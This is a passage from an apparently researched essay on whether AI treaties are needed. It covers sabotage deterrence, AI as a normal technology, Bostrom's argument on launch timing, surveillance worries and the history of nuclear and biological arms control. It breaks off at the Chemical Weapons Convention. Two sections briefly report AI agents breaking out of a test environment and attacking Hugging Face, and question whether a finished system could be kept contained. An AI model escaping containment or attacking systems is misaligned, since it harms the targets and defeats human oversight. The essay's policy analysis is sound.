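Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see without inspectors. It could threaten other targets until the inspectors were let in, but that would be closer to blackmail than deterrence. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor. A country that accepted that line would have to give up frontier AI altogether, so the result would be close to the halt MIRI proposes, but without the treaty.

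### Whether sabotage would be enough

Sabotage may only delay a project. A developer that finds a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed their progress but didn't stop it.

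A government might also decide that it has nothing to lose by risking sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that giving up an AI programme is about as bad for a government as having a rival destroy it. Deterrence then depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. Let *V* be the value a government places on winning, *C* the loss from a failed attempt, and *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds. On average, an attempt is worthwhile if (1 − *s*) × *V* is greater than *s* × *C*. If *V* is ten times *C*, sabotage has to succeed at least about 91% of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile, compared with 50% if *V* and *C* are equal.

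Lower odds might deter a cautious government. But if sabotage is unreliable, the easiest way to strengthen the threat is to raise *C* by threatening power stations, ports or cities as well as data centres. That also makes a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim that MAIM would stop a government determined to win whatever the consequences. They argue that such a government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and that it would reveal its intentions by refusing inspections, which would give others time to consider stronger measures. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a race, though that falls short of the standoff they want.

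### The danger of war by mistake

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a government would dare to carry out the threat. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war, and if Washington expected that, the threat would not deter it.

Mazarr also worries about the opposite mistake. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, or that its intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war. He and his RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other for signs of a breakthrough.

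Hendrycks and Khoja again trace the danger to the race itself. They argue that governments will spy on each other's projects and prepare to attack them anyway, so it is better to agree on the steps and signals in advance. They are probably right that governments will prepare such attacks, but making the threat official isn't necessarily safer, because a public promise to attack puts pressure on leaders to keep it even when the evidence is poor.

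Mazarr proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also invest enough to keep up, and make its data centres, infrastructure and armed forces harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that neither country ever faces sudden defeat. If he is wrong, the pledge would be hard to keep. His plan would also have countries hide, disperse and fortify their AI infrastructure, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

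### The agreements that both strategies need

Both strategies still include some agreements. Aschenbrenner's plan ends with a deal to limit the spread of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend red lines that both sides understand, inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and perhaps shared switches for turning projects off. Hendrycks and Khoja write that simple forms of MAIM need no new treaties, "but more stable forms include verification and enforcement".

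Hendrycks and colleagues therefore disagree with supporters of a treaty largely about the order of steps. They think fear of sabotage will give governments a reason to accept inspectors, whereas Plan A would have inspectors in place before the most dangerous work begins. They also intend the standoff to be temporary, and hope it will give way to a slow intelligence recursion under international supervision, with an agreement on sharing the benefits, which is close to Plan A's final stages.

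Both strategies also depend on alignment, but in different ways. Aschenbrenner assumes that a leader with a year or two to spare could make its superintelligence safe. If it couldn't, the lead would only determine which country lost control first. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion at full speed would likely end in loss of control, so they don't want any country to attempt one. They suggest aiming for something like the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear, though, that governments in a race would accept a risk above 10%.

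Deterrence depends less on alignment at first than a lead does, since it can delay superintelligence even if nobody knows how to control it. But it works only on governments that believe the danger is real or expect rivals to act on that belief. A government that trusted its own engineers to control superintelligence and doubted that its rival would act would go ahead with development.

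## The case that a treaty is unnecessary or dangerous in itself

People who want a halt, a slowdown, a lead or deterrence all expect AI to become so powerful, so quickly, that one mistake or one country's advantage could be permanent. Some opponents of a treaty don't expect that. Others do, but think too many people would die because of a delay, or that the power needed to enforce a treaty would itself be dangerous.

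### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the first view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think people can keep control of AI, as with electricity and the internet, without drastic new policies. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

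Their reason is that a new AI method changes little until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had only replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where errors are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

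Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence a confused idea. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools, including AI, so they would compare an AI system with people using AI, not people working alone. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, an AI system could not easily outwit the people overseeing it.

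They therefore reject nonproliferation, their term for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI. A treaty to halt AI would be an extreme case. The knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect governments to need ever harsher measures to enforce such a policy. Nonproliferation would also leave the world dependent on a few companies' models. A flaw in one model could then affect everyone, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

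They would put most of the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and pay for AI-assisted security testing in hospitals and power grids. These measures help whether an attack comes from a terrorist, a foreign state or an AI system. Their May 2026 update, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that restricting access gains a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

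The update was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who would not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. A treaty to halt AI would do the first two. It would bypass democratic procedure less than an emergency order from the president would, because it would need 67 votes in the US Senate.

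### What the results of 2026 change

The economic claims have held up best. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes tests of AI agents released over roughly two years. Their accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time and whether it detects its own failures. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before doesn't contradict this, because it concerns progress inside one company, not how hospitals or factories use the models.

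Narayanan's view of AI research looks weaker. In the same July 2026 talk, he accepted that a company might soon build an AI system that designs its successor, but expected gains mostly in speed, efficiency and other easily measured things. He thought language models were nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries. Three months later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which calculations are hard even to approximate. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Computers can check a proof, so the result doesn't show that AI has good judgement where checking is hard. But AI can now make creative discoveries in at least one field, which makes a runaway in AI research harder to rule out.

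The claim most relevant to a treaty is that the risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a badly behaved system would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. However, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke out of a test environment. Slow adoption by businesses does not protect against a system that is dangerous before its release. Better cybersecurity would have made the attack harder, so the incident also supports the case for resilience, but it still gives governments a reason to monitor what happens inside AI companies.

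Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. That is a large omission for deciding on a treaty, because fear of a rival's military advantage is a main reason the United States and China might want one and might cheat on it. Armies can be slow to adopt new technology too, but the essay includes no argument that they would be slow enough.

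Critics have challenged the reasoning as well as the evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control it without solving alignment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but says it does not follow that AI is normal. Narayanan partly agrees, since he thinks his framework is right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

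The two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, have not changed their main conclusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still call resilience the most neglected defence. They also announce a research organisation that will study how quickly AI spreads and whether it can improve itself without limit. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had advised governments to be ready to change course if AI did not develop as the two researchers expected.

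That advice fits badly with their support for publishing powerful models. A government can change its spending on resilience later, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Someone who finds their forecast plausible but uncertain could already support resilience and research on how to verify a treaty, but still oppose signing one for now.

### The deaths that earlier AI might prevent

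In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that waiting for superintelligence does harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might find ways to prevent most of those deaths, including deaths from ageing. He compares humanity to a patient considering surgery that might be fatal, for a heart disease that will be fatal if untreated.

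His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. It also assumes that if superintelligence succeeded, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once. This is true if *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

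This compares launching now with never launching. It is more useful to compare launching now with launching later, after researchers have made AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, delay is worthwhile as long as the yearly reduction in the risk of catastrophe outweighs the yearly loss from ordinary deaths. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in this model is when the risk falls to about 19%. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, or about eight months if it starts at 20%.

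These waits may be too short, because the model assumes people have the same chance of dying every year. It converts an average of 40 years left into a 2.5% yearly chance of death, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people are young enough to survive a short delay. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a launch threshold of about 6% risk, though that threshold would rise as today's population aged. If the risk starts at 10%, the best choice under the adjusted model is to wait a few years, rather than launch immediately as in Bostrom's version.

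People who care less about the distant future, or who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, should want longer delays. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later launch, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours moving faster.

### Whether future generations count

All of these calculations leave out people who are not yet born. Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that ten years of safety work would halve it. About 620 million people would die during those ten years at today's rate. Assume that a safe launch would have saved them all, and that the world has 8.3 billion people:

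| Choice | Expected lives lost, counting only people alive today | Expected lives lost, also counting 100 billion future people |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, with a 10% risk | 0.8 billion | 10.8 billion |
| Wait ten years, with a 5% risk | 1.0 billion | 6.0 billion |

Waiting is worse for people alive today. The ten-year wait would have to bring the risk below about 2.7% to be worth it for them. But if future people count equally, waiting is much better, even if there will be only 100 billion of them, roughly as many people as have lived so far.

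Bostrom himself made the argument about future generations in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that each second of delay in colonising our part of the universe could prevent at least a hundred trillion potential lives. But he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He wrote that, from a standard utilitarian point of view, cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

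The two papers are consistent because they count different people. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left the analysis from future generations' point of view for later work, which "might never get done". In the online discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads *Optimal Timing* in *Full speed ahead* as a case for speeding up AI development, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

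A permanent ban might deprive later generations of most of what a safe superintelligence could have given them. In Bostrom's terms, permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Concern for future people therefore supports a treaty that reduces the risk from superintelligence and then ends, and is a reason to worry about a draft with no end date.

Delay would also cost money. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so if earlier AI would have raised it by 1%, each year of waiting would cost more than $1 trillion. The loss would be especially serious for poor countries, though growth can resume after a pause. Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they have.

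The losses from a treaty depend on what it stops. Narayanan thinks that existing models could transform the economy once people solve the practical problems of using them, and that new medicines would still need human trials that often take 10 to 15 years. If he is right, a halt that let companies keep running existing models would lose fewer lives and less wealth than Bostrom estimates. Opponents of a treaty therefore can't easily combine the strongest version of the cost-of-delay argument with the view that AI is a normal technology.

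### A short pause near the end

Bostrom's conclusion is compatible with some treaties. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to move quickly until AI is capable enough to launch, then pause for months or a few years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once researchers have the actual system, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with safety work, so he expects a burst of progress that gradually fades.

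Bostrom thinks a leading company could use its lead to pause development. If American and Chinese developers were level, their governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He considers this less dangerous than an open-ended ban, which might push research into secret projects, the armed forces or reckless states.

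A late pause still needs a lot of preparation. Governments would have to agree on the inspections beforehand, and somebody would have to recognise the right moment to pause. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold suggests that moment would be hard to recognise. Bostrom also assumes that researchers can keep a finished system contained while they test it, and the attack on Hugging Face casts some doubt on that.

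### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

The argument that a ban might require tyranny predates modern AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause enormous destruction, because the products of these technologies might copy themselves and could be made without rare materials or large factories. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and no longer pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

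Joy accepted that this would need verification on an unprecedented scale, online as well as at physical sites, and that it would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He hoped scientists would help by adopting something like a doctor's oath and reporting colleagues who broke it.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose predictions had partly inspired Joy's essay, shared many of the fears but rejected broad relinquishment. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop progress, because it comes from thousands of small, useful advances in many fields. He also argued that a ban would deprive sick people of treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He favoured giving up a few specific things, such as nanomachines that can copy themselves in the wild, and building defences against other dangers, much like the defences against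 computer viruses, which had improved as the viruses did.

Kurzweil's objection is powerful against a ban on whole fields of science but weaker against a limit on very large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. These requirements distinguish today's frontier AI from the technologies Joy feared most, but the difference could shrink if training became cheap.

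### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that present institutions are too weak to survive it.

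In one example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make with glass, metal and an electric current. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people among billions would, and governments could prevent disaster only by stopping them before they acted. In the system he sketches for doing this, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that constantly send data to computers that look for suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend building such a system now, and warns that it could help a tyrant, but he argues that a sufficiently vulnerable world might need surveillance on this scale to survive.

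In other examples, only powerful states can cause the disaster, and competition pushes them towards it. They need a way to restrain each other, such as an effective treaty, but they don't need to watch every citizen. Frontier AI is now closer to this kind of danger, because only governments and large companies can afford to train the most capable models. AI would become more like the easy nuclear weapon if people could build a dangerous system with ordinary computers.

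### Monitoring data centres and monitoring people

Critics of Plan A made the argument again in July 2026, calling its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten with *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The plan would require inspections of chip factories and data centres, but nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Alexander estimates that the rules would raise the regulatory burden on AI chips from about the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile.

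He compares the chip rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which the United States controls from the factory to the pharmacy without having become a police state. The analogy is imperfect because the rules for medicines monitor individuals. Pharmacies record each patient who buys a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The chip rules look less intrusive mainly because ordinary people don't buy these chips.

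He also points out that the Trump administration introduced similar controls in January 2026 with little protest. They require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and to make sure those customers do the same for their own customers. This shows that such rules can exist without a surveillance state, though people can reasonably object more strongly to a permanent international system than to one country's trade rules.

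Inspecting a few thousand data centres is very different from watching billions of people. The sites are large, and most belong to companies that already deal with inspectors. An inspector might ask how many chips a company has and how large its training runs are, without reading any customer's messages. But monitoring data centres could turn into monitoring people in several ways.

The most predictable problem is that the hardware needed to train a given capability falls as methods improve. Plan A says that training one frontier model on consumer devices would currently mean linking 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. The largest successful training run across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised chips. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, as it would in the mid-2030s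 on current trends, Plan A would consider capping sales through tradable permits or redesigning the devices so that they can't train AI. Either measure would affect ordinary buyers, but neither would require monitoring what people do with their computers.

Monitoring could also spread if a treaty restricted ideas, as the draft treaty to halt superintelligence would. Officials can count chips without knowing what anyone thinks, but to find forbidden research they may have to look at messages, publications and private work. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a much narrower law covering people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The episode suggests that governments propose broad controls on information when they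 are frightened, but that legislatures can narrow them.

A ban on possessing models that people have already downloaded would be worse, since police would have to search private computers to enforce it. Plan A avoids these searches by banning only the training of new models for free release. Alexander accepts that this narrower ban is a real loss of freedom.

The length of a pause therefore matters a great deal. Bostrom warns that a pause might last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, when AI would become "ungovernable". A government would then have to let the limits lapse or start monitoring individuals. A pause of a few years is much less likely to reach that point than a halt of several decades, unless methods improve faster than expected. A treaty could reduce the danger by forbidding inspectors to examine personal devices, and by ending if its limits no longer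 work without such searches. That would protect privacy but give up control of AI.

### Who would control the controllers

An authority that inspected only data centres could still become too powerful. If it decided who may train advanced AI, it could favour some companies or countries, and its members might not want to give up that role. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is especially likely to become permanent, because no country would be left to show the others the benefits of going ahead. An international body could also keep finding reasons to extend a pause. Bostrom sees some risk that the enforcement system would lead to world totalitarianism.

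Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls to grow even without bad intentions, because other dual-use digital technologies will follow AI and each may bring calls for new powers over what people can build and publish. They challenge supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. That is a fair demand, and a treaty can meet it better than a series of emergency orders can, because negotiators have to write down what inspectors may do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues weakens those written limits by letting a council amend the treaty without the other parties' consent.

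Supporters reply that a race concentrates power too. Alexander argues that if one company wins, it or its government could control much of the world economy, with little public debate beforehand. Plan A includes publication rules meant to prevent this, and predicts that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

Alexander is less confident than they are. A government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on freely available models, and drop the duty to publish research. For people who fear concentrated power, a treaty may be better than a race only if those two rules take effect together.

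## What treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons achieved

People on every side of the argument about an AI treaty appeal to the history of arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. The record is fairly short. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with rules for checking compliance, but only two major ones for other weapons since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that governments have abandoned.

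It is also hard to tell what a treaty achieved, because states usually sign treaties that suit them. A state that keeps its promise not to build a weapon may never have wanted one.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer developed and why it failed.

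The first version was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped to draft. The report argued that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and other bomb materials and run every dangerous plant itself. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be left defenceless if the system collapsed.

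Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed to negotiate at the UN, made the plan tougher before presenting it in June. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Private companies would keep mining and refining uranium. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

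Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. The Security Council would then oversee compliance, with the veto still in place, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

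In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 warheads between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

The order of steps was an obstacle because the early stages of any such plan favour one side. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Inspections raised a similar problem, because any system thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where the Soviet plants were.

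The veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. His critics pointed out that if a country broke the agreement, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. The same reasoning applies to the draft treaty to halt superintelligence, under which the United States and China could each block decisions. Their power to veto punishment would change little, but they could do more harm by vetoing inspections, because other governments might then never learn of a violation.

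Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and historians think Stalin was determined to have a bomb. Many American officials saw no need to hurry. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good enough uranium. By mid-1946 the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviet government had similar motives.

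Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that governments may seriously consider radical plans when a technology is shocking enough, but that their support can be shallow and short-lived. They think an agreement would have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong, because each could then have given up the same things at the same time. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. In a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

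The United States leads China in AI by months and has no monopoly, so the two countries could make more equal concessions than Truman and Stalin could. But Truman's officials had the example of Hiroshima to persuade them, and no AI system has yet caused a disaster on that scale.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is far less ambitious than the Baruch Plan. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to pursue disarmament. All other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and got access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

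The superpowers wanted the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for their own reasons. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised both, and they began working together to keep other countries from developing nuclear weapons, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. By then each could destroy the other, so neither was trying to protect a monopoly.

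The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks compliance. Countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors in. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that the agency cannot punish anyone. If its 35-country board concludes that a state is breaking the rules, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

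For two decades inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what countries reported about the sites they had declared. In 1991 the coalition that defeated Iraq discovered a secret nuclear programme there. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The agency responded by also looking for undeclared sites, and in 1997 it introduced an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

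Countries still managed to hide nuclear work. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and the agency largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors have been more effective once they knew where to look. They documented Iran's programme in detail after 2002, and they verified disarmament in Iraq in the 1990s and in Libya after 2003.

North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993, after a dispute with inspectors, and suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it had to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has kept its weapons. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty could do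 the same, unless the treaty required a full notice period after each new announcement.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than most people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Four countries had them in 1963, and nine have them today. Of the five newcomers, China tested before the treaty existed, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. According to CSIS, no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

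### Whether the treaty slowed the spread

A low number of nuclear states doesn't prove that the treaty worked. Sceptics think it mainly attracted countries that didn't want the bomb. South Africa, for example, built six bombs outside the treaty and joined in 1991, after dismantling them. Alliances also helped limit the number. South Korea gave up a weapons programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which was protecting it, and ratified the treaty in 1975.

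Researchers have tried to separate these effects statistically. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. It describes a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu as the most advanced. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with otherwise very similar non-members so that countries with little interest in the bomb would not distort the result.

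Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. But their method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has reason to hide it. They calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Nuclear programmes are also rare and secret, so a few changes to the list of cases can alter the results.

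Inspections are another reason to think the treaty made some difference. They make a secret weapons program harder to run and more likely to provoke sanctions, even for a government that joined before it wanted a bomb. A new leader who regrets joining has to cheat under inspection or leave publicly. Both are possible, as Iraq and North Korea showed, but they are riskier than building a bomb without having joined. The treaty probably restrained some countries, while many more would not have built a bomb anyway.

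The treaty is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) mainly blames a dispute over whether to mention Iran's violations. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* quotes the conference president calling the failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty remains in force, and inspections don't depend on agreement at these conferences.

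### American, Soviet and Russian limits

The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own weapons. Their first agreements, in 1972, restricted missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither country would let the other's inspectors in then, so each checked compliance mainly by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

The freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on training compute has the same weakness, because better algorithms can make AI more capable without more compute. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that the talks of the 1970s still helped make real cuts possible later.

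The START treaty of 1991 brought those cuts and much closer checks. Each country could inspect the other's bases, sometimes at short notice. Inspectors also stayed around the clock outside certain missile factories and could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped the permanent inspectors but kept regular visits and exchanges of data. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

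The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and in 2019 it left a treaty on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of breaking it. Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later over Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but without inspections neither could be as sure that the other was complying.

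New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but President Trump declined and said he wanted a broader agreement that included China (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*). Its expiry left the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In late September, talks on a replacement had not begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). According to an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is much less than agreeing to limit weapons (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

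The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. The end of the Cold War explains much of the decline, because it made huge arsenals look pointless before the largest cuts took place. But taking weapons apart is expensive and unpleasant, and The National Interest's *The Five Most Important Arms-Control Agreements* argues that the United States and Russia might have put it off without START's deadlines. The treaties also let each government confirm that the other was making the cuts, though they deteriorated when relations between the two countries did.

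### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Parties exchange some information voluntarily, hold review conferences, and can raise suspicions with each other or with the UN Security Council. Governments spent years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials feared that inspectors would expose the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, and doubted that inspections would catch a determined cheat.

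The Soviet Union broke the treaty even though it was one of the three countries that looked after the treaty's official documents. Soon after signing, it set up a secret network of laboratories and factories, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

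Without inspections, honest countries also could not prove their honesty. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly continuing their program.

There is little sign that the treaty restrained either superpower. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme before signing, and the Soviet Union expanded its own afterwards. The treaty may have done more to discourage smaller countries, and it gives governments a legal basis for objecting to any programme they discover. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres credits the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. That is hard to test,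 since governments may also have avoided biological weapons because they are difficult to control and could infect the attacker's own people.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

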